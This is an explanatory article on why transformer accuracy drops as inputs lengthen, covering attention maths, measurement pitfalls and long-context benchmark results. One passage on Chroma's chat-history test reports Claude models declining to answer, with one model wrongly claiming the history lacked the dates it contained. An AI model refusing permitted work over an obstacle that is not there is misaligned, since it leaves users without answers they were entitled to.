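# How transformer accuracy falls as inputs grow longer, and which attention designs reduce the fall

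## How attention reads a long input, and how length effects are measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through attention, an operation in which each piece of the text can draw information from other pieces. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models today are transformers. Inputs have since grown much longer, and several current models accept up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Context Length*).

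Transformers often answer less accurately when the same kind of task comes with more text, and accuracy can start to fall long before the input reaches the model's context window, the largest input it accepts. Understanding why this happens, and judging the attention designs that are supposed to help, requires some arithmetic and caution in reading charts of accuracy by input length.

### From tokens to attention weights

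A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately.

Attention works with three further vectors per token, which the model computes by multiplying the token's vector by matrices it learned in training. The query works like a search request. The key is the label that requests match against, and the value is the content that a match delivers. To update token $i$, the model compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ that it may see, which gives a score:

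$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

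A layer runs this computation several times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is called a head, and the original model had eight per layer. Different heads can pick out different things, such as grammatical relations or a name. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

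Now suppose that the answer to a question depends on a single token somewhere in the input, the evidence. Write $s^*$ for its score against the query at the point where the model answers. The weight on the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{\exp(s^*)}{\exp(s^*) + \sum_{j} \exp(s_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other visible tokens. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, count a retrieval as successful when $a^*$ reaches some threshold $\tau$. That happens exactly when

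$$s^* - \log \sum_j \exp(s_j) \;\geq\; \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of one half, the right-hand side is zero, so $\exp(s^*)$ must match the sum of all the other exponentials, not just the largest one. Each token added to the input adds a positive term to that sum, so $a^*$ shrinks if the existing scores stay the same. How much this affects trained models is a separate question, because the evidence may also score higher in longer inputs. Also, $a^*$ describes one query in one head of one layer. A model has many of these, so a small weight in one head doesn't by itself mean a wrong answer.

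### Why inputs once stopped at 512 tokens

A head that compares the query of each of $n$ tokens with $n$ keys makes $n^2$ comparisons. That is about 262,000 for 512 tokens and about 16.8 million for 4,096 tokens, so an input eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons. Hiding later tokens removes roughly half of the comparisons, but the growth is still quadratic. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention needs less computation than recurrent networks when the input has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, which was usually true of the sentences in machine translation.

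*BERT* (2018), which presented a widely used model for language understanding, limited inputs to 512 tokens. Even inputs of that length took so much computation that 90% of the training steps used only 128 tokens. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes attention's quadratic growth with input length as mainly a memory problem.

So people cut their documents to fit. Park, Vyas and Shah (2022), in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, found that more than half of the texts in a collection of news articles and in another of EU laws were longer than 512 tokens. The usual baseline kept only the beginning of each text. When they reordered the laws so that the most informative sections came last, the baseline's F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels) fell from 73.1 to 70.5. That loss is modest, but about half of the laws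 were short enough to need no cutting. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, mention two alternatives, each with a drawback. Splitting a document into chunks can lose connections between the chunks, and selecting relevant passages first carries any selection mistake into the answer.

If truncation removes the evidence needed to answer a question, the model will probably get it wrong however good its attention is. A chart of accuracy against document length does not separate this failure from any other.

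### Three ways to measure a length effect

The easiest way to measure length effects is to group the natural documents in an existing test by length and compute the accuracy for each group. *DLUE* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this for a collection of document tasks. Scores fell with length on most of them, but not on the task of judging whether a contract supports a given statement. This may be because the statement followed from the contract 34% of the time for contracts under 1,000 words and 76% of the time for those over 5,000, so a model biased towards "yes" would appear to improve with length.

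Long and short documents tend to differ in more than length. *LongBench v2*, by Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), has 503 multiple-choice questions about real documents. Human experts, with 15 minutes per question, got 47.2% right on the shortest documents, 59.1% on the middle range and 53.7% on the longest. The mix of tasks differs between the ranges, so these scores don't isolate the effect of length. For this reason, Bai and colleagues advise comparing different models within a range rather than one model across ranges. Pooling sources causes a similar problem. Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, suspected that their chart for one test was jagged because the test combined several datasets with different typical lengths.

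Truncation can also flatten a plot of scores against document length. Xu and colleagues found that scores on questions about whole books and film scripts leveled off once documents passed 20,000 tokens. Those documents far exceeded the models' input limits, so the models received no more text as documents grew, and the level scores are not evidence that the models are robust to longer inputs.

Statistical analysis can partly separate the effect of length from the effects of other task properties. Qin, Barker and colleagues tested four models on 6,550 questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and estimated the separate contributions of length and three other properties. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length within a task was associated with a loss of 1.66 percentage points. The same move was associated with a loss of 2.14 points for the share of the text that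 is evidence, 1.60 for the number of dependent reasoning steps, and 1.10 for how widely the evidence is scattered. These are associations, and the length estimate doesn't isolate the effect of adding irrelevant text, because holding the evidence's *share* constant as the text grows means the amount of evidence grows too. The estimates still support the argument in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) that judging tasks by input length alone groups together very different tasks.

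Length effects can also be measured by the distance between two linked pieces of text rather than by total input length, because a 100,000-token document may hold everything a question needs in one paragraph. Coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, suits this approach well. Qin, Feng and Van Durme grouped pairs of these expressions by the distance between them, from under 8 tokens to 512 or more. A single document can supply both near and distant pairs, so comparisons between them are less affected by differences between documents.

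It doesn't remove the differences between pairs. Accuracy in that experiment peaked at distances of 16 to 32 tokens, but if only distance mattered, the closest pairs should have been the easiest. Distant pairs may well be a different kind of link, since pronouns tend to stay near their names, and they have more rival mentions between them. Where a model processes the text in segments, a distant pair is also more likely to be split across segments. A cleaner test sets the distances deliberately. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) describes one with about ten relevant pieces per input, in which the researchers vary both the pieces' positions and the distances between them.

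The most controlled way to measure length effects is to keep the question and the evidence fixed and change only the text around them. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false problems that need two facts, such as that A is younger than B and that C is younger than A. They put each fact in its own paragraph and added filler to lengthen the input from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The filler was either copies of the two paragraphs, paragraphs from other problems of the same type, or passages from unrelated books. They placed the key paragraphs at the start, in the middle, at the end, or at random positions.

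*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) sets out two checks for tests that pad a short task with extra text. Models should solve the short version, because otherwise there is no accuracy for the added length to reduce. They should also fail when the text is removed, because otherwise the test partly measures what they remember from training. The second check matters because GPT-4o answered 40% of the single-document questions in *LongBench v2* correctly without seeing any document, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

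Even then, adding filler changes more than the token count. It moves evidence at the start of the input further from a question at the end, and it spreads randomly placed facts further apart, so the distance effect returns. The filler may also distract the model from the evidence. Bansal and colleagues planted one bug in a code repository and showed the model more and more of the surrounding code, all of which could plausibly contain a bug. A drop in accuracy there could come from the extra tokens or from the extra places where the bug could be.

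Some tasks can't be padded without distorting them, so *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves one group of tasks at their original lengths. It is hard to make a test both controlled and realistic. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), length and difficulty don't vary independently in real documents. Assembled inputs let researchers vary them separately, but are somewhat less like what people actually give models.

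### Within the training length and beyond it

In any design, accuracy on a long input depends partly on whether the model was trained on inputs of that length. The training length is the length of the longest input used in training, and it can be shorter than the context window. If accuracy falls within the training length, unfamiliar length can't be the cause. Beyond the training length, the model has to extrapolate to positions and distances that it wasn't trained on. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their position encoding might allow this.

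The drop in *Same Task, More Tokens* seems to have occurred within the models' training lengths. Average accuracy over five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68 by 3,000 tokens, far fewer than those models could accept. This can't be confirmed, because outsiders usually know a commercial model's context window but not its training length. Training length is also a less definite boundary than the definition suggests. A 400-token input was within BERT's training length, but 90% of BERT's training steps used inputs of at most 128 tokens.

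Huang and colleagues test inputs of up to a million tokens, and when an input exceeds a model's context window, they remove the middle of it. The model's score then includes the effect of the missing text, so it fairly describes what a user would get but is weak evidence about attention.

### Averages, absolute drops and relative drops

Here is an invented example. Three imaginary models take a four-option multiple-choice test with equally many questions in each of four length buckets.

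| Model (invented) | Under 8,000 tokens | 8,000–16,000 | 16,000–32,000 | 32,000–64,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| C | 50% | 44% | 38% | 30% | 40.5% |

Models A and B have the same average but opposite curves, so the average doesn't show that B is better for checking long contracts. Uneven buckets make the average more misleading. If the shortest bucket holds 70% of the questions and each of the others holds 10%, A scores 84% and B scores 66%, though neither model has changed. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found this effect in practice. In *100-LongBench*, they report that a model's average on a dataset stays close to its score in whichever length range holds the most examples. Huang and colleagues instead favor long inputs, weighting scores by the width of the interval between test lengths. Their lengths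 double from 8,000 to a million, so the final interval carries about half the weight.

From the shortest bucket to the longest, A loses 30 points and C loses 20, so C is steadier by absolute drop. But A is steadier by relative drop, because it loses a third of its starting accuracy while C loses 40%. Both calculations are correct. The absolute drop counts extra mistakes per hundred questions, while the relative drop measures the fraction of a model's short-input accuracy that is lost. A weak model's absolute drop is limited because it has fewer points to lose.

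Yang and colleagues prefer the relative version. They average a model's scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get its base ability $B$, and for a longer length $l$ with score $S_l$ they report $(S_l - B)/B$. This changes how models rank. Of four models tested on long inputs, Qwen2.5-14B had the best average score (40.7) but the worst relative change (−31.1%), while Llama 3.1-8B averaged 36.3 and had the best relative change (−17.4%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tests ran to 128,000 tokens. That is within Llama's claimed limit, but Qwen's original limit was 32,000 and it needed a technique for stretching its position encoding to go further, so part of its loss may be a failure to extrapolate.

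Relative drops can also mislead because they don't account for guessing. On a true-or-false test, a model that can't use the text at all still gets about half the answers right. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.68, a relative drop of 26%. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, accuracy falls from 0.42 to 0.18, a drop of 57%.

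## How far accuracy falls as inputs grow

No single figure describes how much accuracy models lose on long inputs, because the loss depends at least as much on the task as on the model. The best current models can find planted passages in a million tokens with almost no errors, but models with near-perfect retrieval scores can do no better than guessing when they have to follow a long series of changes.

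### Needle tests and their successors

For a few years, most of the evidence that models could use long inputs came from needle-in-a-haystack tests, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else and asks a question that the sentence answers. Models soon scored close to 100% at every length. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), these scores prove little because the question usually repeats the needle's words, so the model only has to match them. *RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by adding several needles and tasks that require gathering information from across the text. The best models later reached the top of the scale on the gathering tasks too, so *ATLAS* (Huang and colleagues) replaced them.

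A harder descendant is MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same kind of request several times, and the model has to return, say, the reply to the third one. The eight-needle version contains eight such requests, so seven of them act as competing filler. The website CodingFleet reproduces the scores that OpenAI published when it announced GPT-5.5:

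| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% |

The two models stay within three points of each other up to 128,000 tokens. After that GPT-5.4 loses more than half of its score, while GPT-5.5 loses about nine points. (GPT-5.5 also *gains* four points from one bucket to the next, so small differences in this table probably mean little.)

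OpenAI's next generation nearly closed the gap. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.4, released about six months earlier, in March, had scored 36.6% in the longest range.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, but CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% for the longest inputs. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic's model got much worse at this task between versions or the two numbers come from different test set-ups.

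In GraphWalks, another test that model developers report, the model receives a network as a long list of connections and must, for example, find the points that lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5's score on this task fell from 91.1 (F1, out of 100) at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Chroma points out that longer GraphWalks inputs contain bigger networks, so the problem also gets harder as the input grows.

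Long projects don't always require long inputs. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let its coding agent Codex keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. Good performance by such a system on a week of work is weak evidence of how well its attention handles a million tokens at once.

### Twenty-six models from 8,000 to a million tokens

ATLAS covers many more abilities than these tests. Huang and colleagues ran 26 models on 6,438 items at eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. Three abilities are basic: retrieval (eight-needle MRCR), combining scattered facts, and multi-step reasoning (GraphWalks). Four are closer to practical use: finding the passages that answer a question, learning a classification from labeled examples, understanding code, and remembering conversations. The code tasks start at 32,000 tokens because a whole repository doesn't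 fit in less.

For each ability, Huang and colleagues compute the area under the curve of score against length. If $s(\ell_i)$ is the score at the $i$-th length and $\ell_n$ is the longest length included, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Each interval contributes the average of the scores at its two ends. The calculation is done once for the range up to 128,000 tokens and once for the range up to a million. In the longer range, the last interval has half of the weight, and all the intervals up to 128,000 tokens together have only about 12%.

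The area under the curve (AUC) is an average over lengths, so it understates the drop in accuracy at the longest ones. If a model scores 80 at every length up to 512,000 tokens and 40 at a million, its accuracy at the longest length has halved, but its AUC is about 70, only one eighth below 80.

The overall score makes the loss look smaller still. It is the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards its smallest input) of the average AUC of the basic abilities, the average AUC of the applied ones, and a score on the tasks left at their original lengths. That last score is the same in both ranges, so it can't fall.

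Extending the input range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5% (from 77.1 to 70.5), and GLM-4.7, an open model running without step-by-step reasoning, lost the most, 60.5% (from 39.9 to 15.8). Claude's separate averages for basic and applied abilities fell by 13% and 12%, so its overall drop is smaller partly because one component of the score can't change. Statistical noise is a minor issue, since the 95% confidence intervals are typically one or two points either way.

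The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led up to 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 led over the full range, and GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place to eighth.

GPT-5.2's drop may have little to do with attention. *Long Context Benchmarks* puts the model's window at 256,000 tokens. With the middle of longer inputs cut out, the model would have seen only half of each 512,000-token input and a quarter of each million-token one. This would explain why its retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 and its question-answering score from 74.9 to 30.5, while it still scored 98.0 over the full range at learning from labeled examples. Cutting the middle often removes the one passage a question depends on, but it leaves plenty of labeled examples.

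A cut can't explain everything, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, and its retrieval score still fell from 85.0 to 49.7.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both weak use of long text and inputs that overflow the context window. Some of the steepest drops in their data start at that length: GLM-4.7 scores 30.1 at 128,000 tokens and 7.0 at 256,000. Below 128,000 tokens, where most of the models are within or near their windows, the typical curve is smoother, and each doubling of the input lowers the score by roughly the same number of points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash continue to decline gradually beyond that length, losing another 5 to 15 points by a million tokens. The decline inside a large enough window is therefore better described as gradual.

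Models that reason step by step before answering tended to lose less in ATLAS, but reasoning didn't reliably reduce a given model's loss. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost less than 25%, while the models without reasoning lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation, and the three models that appear on their leaderboard both with and without reasoning support that caution. Kimi K2.5 lost less with reasoning (27% against 32%), but Qwen3.5 lost more (23% against 20%) and so did GLM-5 (31% against 25%). Reasoning did raise all three models' scores in both ranges.

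### Why some tasks lose more than others

In ATLAS, accuracy fell most on retrieval and question answering and least on code. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite, since accuracy stayed high on retrieval but fell sharply on other abilities. It tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and grouped long-input tasks by what the model has to do with the text.

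In recall tasks, the model has to find an answer that appears somewhere in the input. Yen and colleagues took their recall tasks from older tests, including the needle tasks in RULER. A longer input gives the model more text to search, but answering is no harder once it has found the right place.

State tracking is different because no passage contains the answer. In one of the six tasks, the input describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long list of swaps, and the model has to work out where the balls on one table end up. A person could do this perfectly with pen and paper. The task requires only the current positions, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the input. But a longer input contains more swaps, and missing one at that table can make the answer wrong.

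Errors compound quickly in state tracking. Suppose a model handles each relevant swap correctly 99% of the time, however long the input is. It gets through 10 relevant swaps without a mistake in 90% of cases. An input 16 times as long has 160 relevant swaps, and the model gets through all of them without a mistake in only 20% of cases. Accuracy has fallen by 78% in relative terms, even though length had no effect on any single step. A steep fall in state-tracking accuracy is therefore real and matters to anyone running an agent for hours, but it is poor evidence that attention itself gets worse.

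In pattern learning, accuracy should rise with input length, because more text means more data and a higher best achievable score. The model is given a set of observations, such as past rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two players or the games of a top chess player, and has to predict what comes next. If accuracy stays flat as the input grows, the model isn't using the extra data, and if accuracy falls, the harm from the added length outweighed the benefit of that data.

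As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly level, state tracking declined steadily, and pattern learning improved in some models before it fell. In the worst case on the new tasks, a model lost 80% of the score it had at 8,000 tokens.

That 80% is an extreme, and the averages behind it differ a lot between models. Yen and colleagues also express scores as standard deviations above or below the mean over all models and lengths. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 2.04 to 0.82 in state tracking between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but only from 1.00 to 0.91 in pattern learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 0.68 to 0.93 in pattern learning. Among commercial models, the large declines up to 128,000 tokens are in state tracking, and the large losses in pattern learning come from open models.

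"Level" recall also needs some qualification. Yen and colleagues ran MRCR (with four needles) and GraphWalks on the same open models, which makes it possible to compare the tests directly. These are the scores at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens for three models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Simple recall | MRCR, four needles | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 91.1 → 62.8 | 75.1 → 42.7 |
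| Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 → 94.5 | 73.3 → 29.9 | 42.9 → 33.2 |
| Kimi Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 81.5 | 68.5 → 55.1 |

Differences in test difficulty largely explain why LEAPS and ATLAS disagree. In ATLAS, Huang and colleagues measure retrieval with eight similar "needles" (passages the model must find) in inputs of up to a million tokens, while the recall average in LEAPS comes from easier tests. Models find a passage much less reliably when the input contains others like it. Older models can lose accuracy even on simple recall, where Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 99.5 to 72.5.

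A few of the zeros and near-zeros in LEAPS come from token limits. Yen and colleagues gave reasoning models about 16,000 tokens for thinking on top of the input, and with 128,000-token inputs the total exceeded some models' context windows. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 59.6 on recall at 64,000 tokens and 0 at 128,000. Other models used up their thinking tokens. A Qwen3.5 model tried to write out every swap in the cup task and had reached swap 817 when it hit the limit. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought little further improvement. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, which would be the obvious method in practice.

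At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were still nearly perfect on recall. On the cups task, a similar task with piles of coins, and a simulated market, they often scored no better than a naive guess. These results use only 50 samples per task, so small differences between models could be chance, but the gap between recall and the other tasks is far too large to be.

### A fixed task in a longer text

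The state-tracking tasks get harder as they get longer, so they can't isolate the effect of extra text. In the Chroma report, published in July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to keep the task constant as the input grew. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on a modified needle test with eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published its code.

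The main change was to the wording of the needles. For each of two topics, the team wrote eight needles that answered the same question but resembled it to different degrees, as measured by embedding models (programs that turn text into vectors, with similar meanings close together). In short texts, the stronger models could answer from any of the needles. As the filler grew, accuracy fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. Since the models could match the same needles to the question in short texts, the difficulty of the match alone can't explain the failures in long ones. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test.

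Accuracy fell further when the filler included sentences that resembled the answer. For example, when the question asked about advice from a college *classmate*, Chroma added advice from a college *professor*. Even one such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the damage grew with input length. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences into a random order. This is surprising because a needle might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Chroma offers no mechanism for the result, but it shows that the arrangement of the filler affects accuracy in such tests, as well as its length.

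Chroma ran a more realistic test with 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. It compared models' accuracy when given the full histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and when given extracts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the extracts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates it needed, although it did. Declining to answer and giving a confident wrong answer both count as errors, but for many users declining is much less harmful.

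Chroma also asked models to copy a text of 25 to 10,000 words in which every word but one was the same. All the models did worse as the text got longer. The score is adjusted for length, so a constant rate of small errors would not have changed it. Some models repeated the common word until they hit their output limit, and Gemini models produced words that weren't in the input, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. Because the output grows with the input, it's unclear from this test whether the models had trouble reading long texts or writing them.

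These were the leading models of mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores suggest that newer models handle competing passages far better, so Chroma's results are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often today's models fail.

### Does accuracy fall off a cliff?

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report a much more sudden decline than the one in ATLAS. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, 1,000 reading-comprehension questions about texts of many lengths. Its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed around 0.565 until the text filled 40% of the window. It dropped from 0.556 to 0.302 between 40% and 50%, then stayed near 0.28. They place the threshold at 43.2%, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

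Wang and colleagues left every text at its natural length, which they argue gives stronger evidence that length causes the drop in accuracy. This avoids the side effects of cutting and padding, but long and short documents also differ in other ways that could contribute to the drop.

The short texts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about brief passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, which has questions about whole stories. NarrativeQA supplies the texts on both sides of the sharp drop in accuracy, so the switch between datasets doesn't directly explain it. But NarrativeQA mixes film scripts with books, which tend to be longer. If the mix shifts from mostly scripts to mostly books around 50,000 tokens, scores could drop there even if length had no effect.

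A more serious problem with the analysis is that Wang and colleagues discard every F1 score of exactly 0 or 1 before looking for a threshold. Any answer that contains the reference answer word for word gets an F1 of 1, so this removes the plainly right answers along with the complete failures. The threshold is then estimated only from partial matches.

They also present the agreement of five detection methods, whose estimates have a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points, as a sign of robustness. Their agreement on a threshold between 40% and 50% of the window is much weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the methods could have found one at 20% or 80%. Four of them look for a peak only between 30% and 60% and share the same filtering rules, and the fifth looks between 35% and 55%.

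The curve is also unclear at short input lengths. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the SQuAD texts fill 5% to 10% of the context window, which would be at least 6,500 tokens, but elsewhere that the texts are about 1,000 tokens long, which is less than 1% of the window.

Finally, 55,000 tokens is beyond Qwen2.5's original 32,000-token limit, so the drop could be a failure of length extrapolation, which would reflect this model's training rather than long inputs in general. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy may well fall sharply, but this experimental design can't show that length causes the fall.

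## Whether length itself or competing content does the damage

Filler might lower accuracy simply by adding tokens, whatever they contain, or mainly by adding text that resembles the evidence. If length is the problem, inputs have to get shorter or models have to change, but if similar text is the problem, a user can keep a long input and remove the misleading parts.

Levy and colleagues found early signs in 2024 that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell even when the filler was only copies of the key paragraphs, so that the models didn't have to pick out relevant text from irrelevant text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the drop was smaller than with irrelevant filler. In most models, passages from unrelated books did more harm than paragraphs from similar problems. The researchers had expected the opposite, because unrelated passages should be easier to dismiss.

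That result may be weaker evidence against competition than it seems, because Levy and colleagues excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the question. Their similar filler therefore looked like the evidence but contained no rival answer. They also found that models' written reasoning omitted key facts more often in longer inputs, so some errors may have come from failing to find the evidence.

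### Evidence that models can recite but not use

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out failure to find the evidence as the cause of lower accuracy on long inputs. They took problems that models solve well in short form, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the input, where models tend to find text easily. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables (VarSum), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval).

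In a separate run, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the two, Llama 3.1 8B still copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Copying was less reliable in other cases. Llama's rate of exact copies fell by 17 points on VarSum, and that of Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell by 29 points on MMLU.

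Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with whitespace, and in a further test they masked the filler, which means that the model could not attend to it but the evidence and question kept their original positions. Finally, they put visible whitespace *before* the evidence, so that the evidence sat right next to the question. These are the accuracies with 30,000 tokens of filler:

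| Model and task | No filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96–97% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 7.3% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66–68% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 49.0% |
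| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71% | 36.4% | 40.0% | 49.4% | 56.3% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | 33.8% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 26.9% | 25.0% |

Llama's VarSum accuracy fell from 97% on the short version to 47% on the long, masked version, although the model could attend only to the evidence and the question in both. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone reduces accuracy.

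The last column arguably supports this more strongly than the masking does, because accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points even with the evidence next to the question and no text to distract the model. Comparing the two whitespace columns gives a rough idea of how much distance matters. On VarSum, Llama lost 48 points with the whitespace between the evidence and the question and 20 with it in front of both, so more than half of the 48-point loss seems to come from distance. On MMLU it lost about 20 points either way.

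The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and scores did not change steadily with length. Llama's masked VarSum score was 73% at 15,000 tokens, 27% at 26,250 and 47% at 30,000. Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o still solved every VarSum problem and lost one point on MMLU and seven on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on GSM8K.

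The copying test shows that a model can find the evidence when asked to copy it. But the model solves the problem in a separate run with a different prompt, and it may attend to the evidence less strongly then.

### The same length with different filler

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured this attention while varying the text around the evidence. The evidence was a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and each input ended by asking for that code. Liu surrounded the evidence with neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), competing filler (statements of the same form, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51) or masked filler. The evidence, its position and the total length stayed the same.

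Neutral filler did almost no damage. With it, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed at 0.96 to 1.00 at every length up to 32,000 tokens. With competing filler, its accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the four other models also lost little accuracy with neutral filler, though Liu reports this only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 0.91 by 2,000 tokens.

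In the competing condition, the nouns came from a short list, so some statements gave a different code for the river, and nothing in the question indicated which code was right. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no statement contradicted the evidence and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. The lower range is about what picking at random among two to four stated codes would give. At 32,000 tokens, the average input had about 50 contradicting statements, so random picking would succeed about 2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than that.

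The large drop Liu reported therefore mostly measures how models handle contradictory inputs. Statements that only looked like the evidence did little harm, which fits what Levy and colleagues saw when they excluded rival answers. But every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much harm similar but non-contradictory statements do in long inputs.

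To measure attention, Liu picked the eight heads that put the most weight on the evidence in the short input and averaged their weight on it in every other condition. The average weight was 0.51 to 0.77 in short inputs, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing filler. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct answer lost almost no probability until the weight fell to about 0.35, and lost a lot below that.

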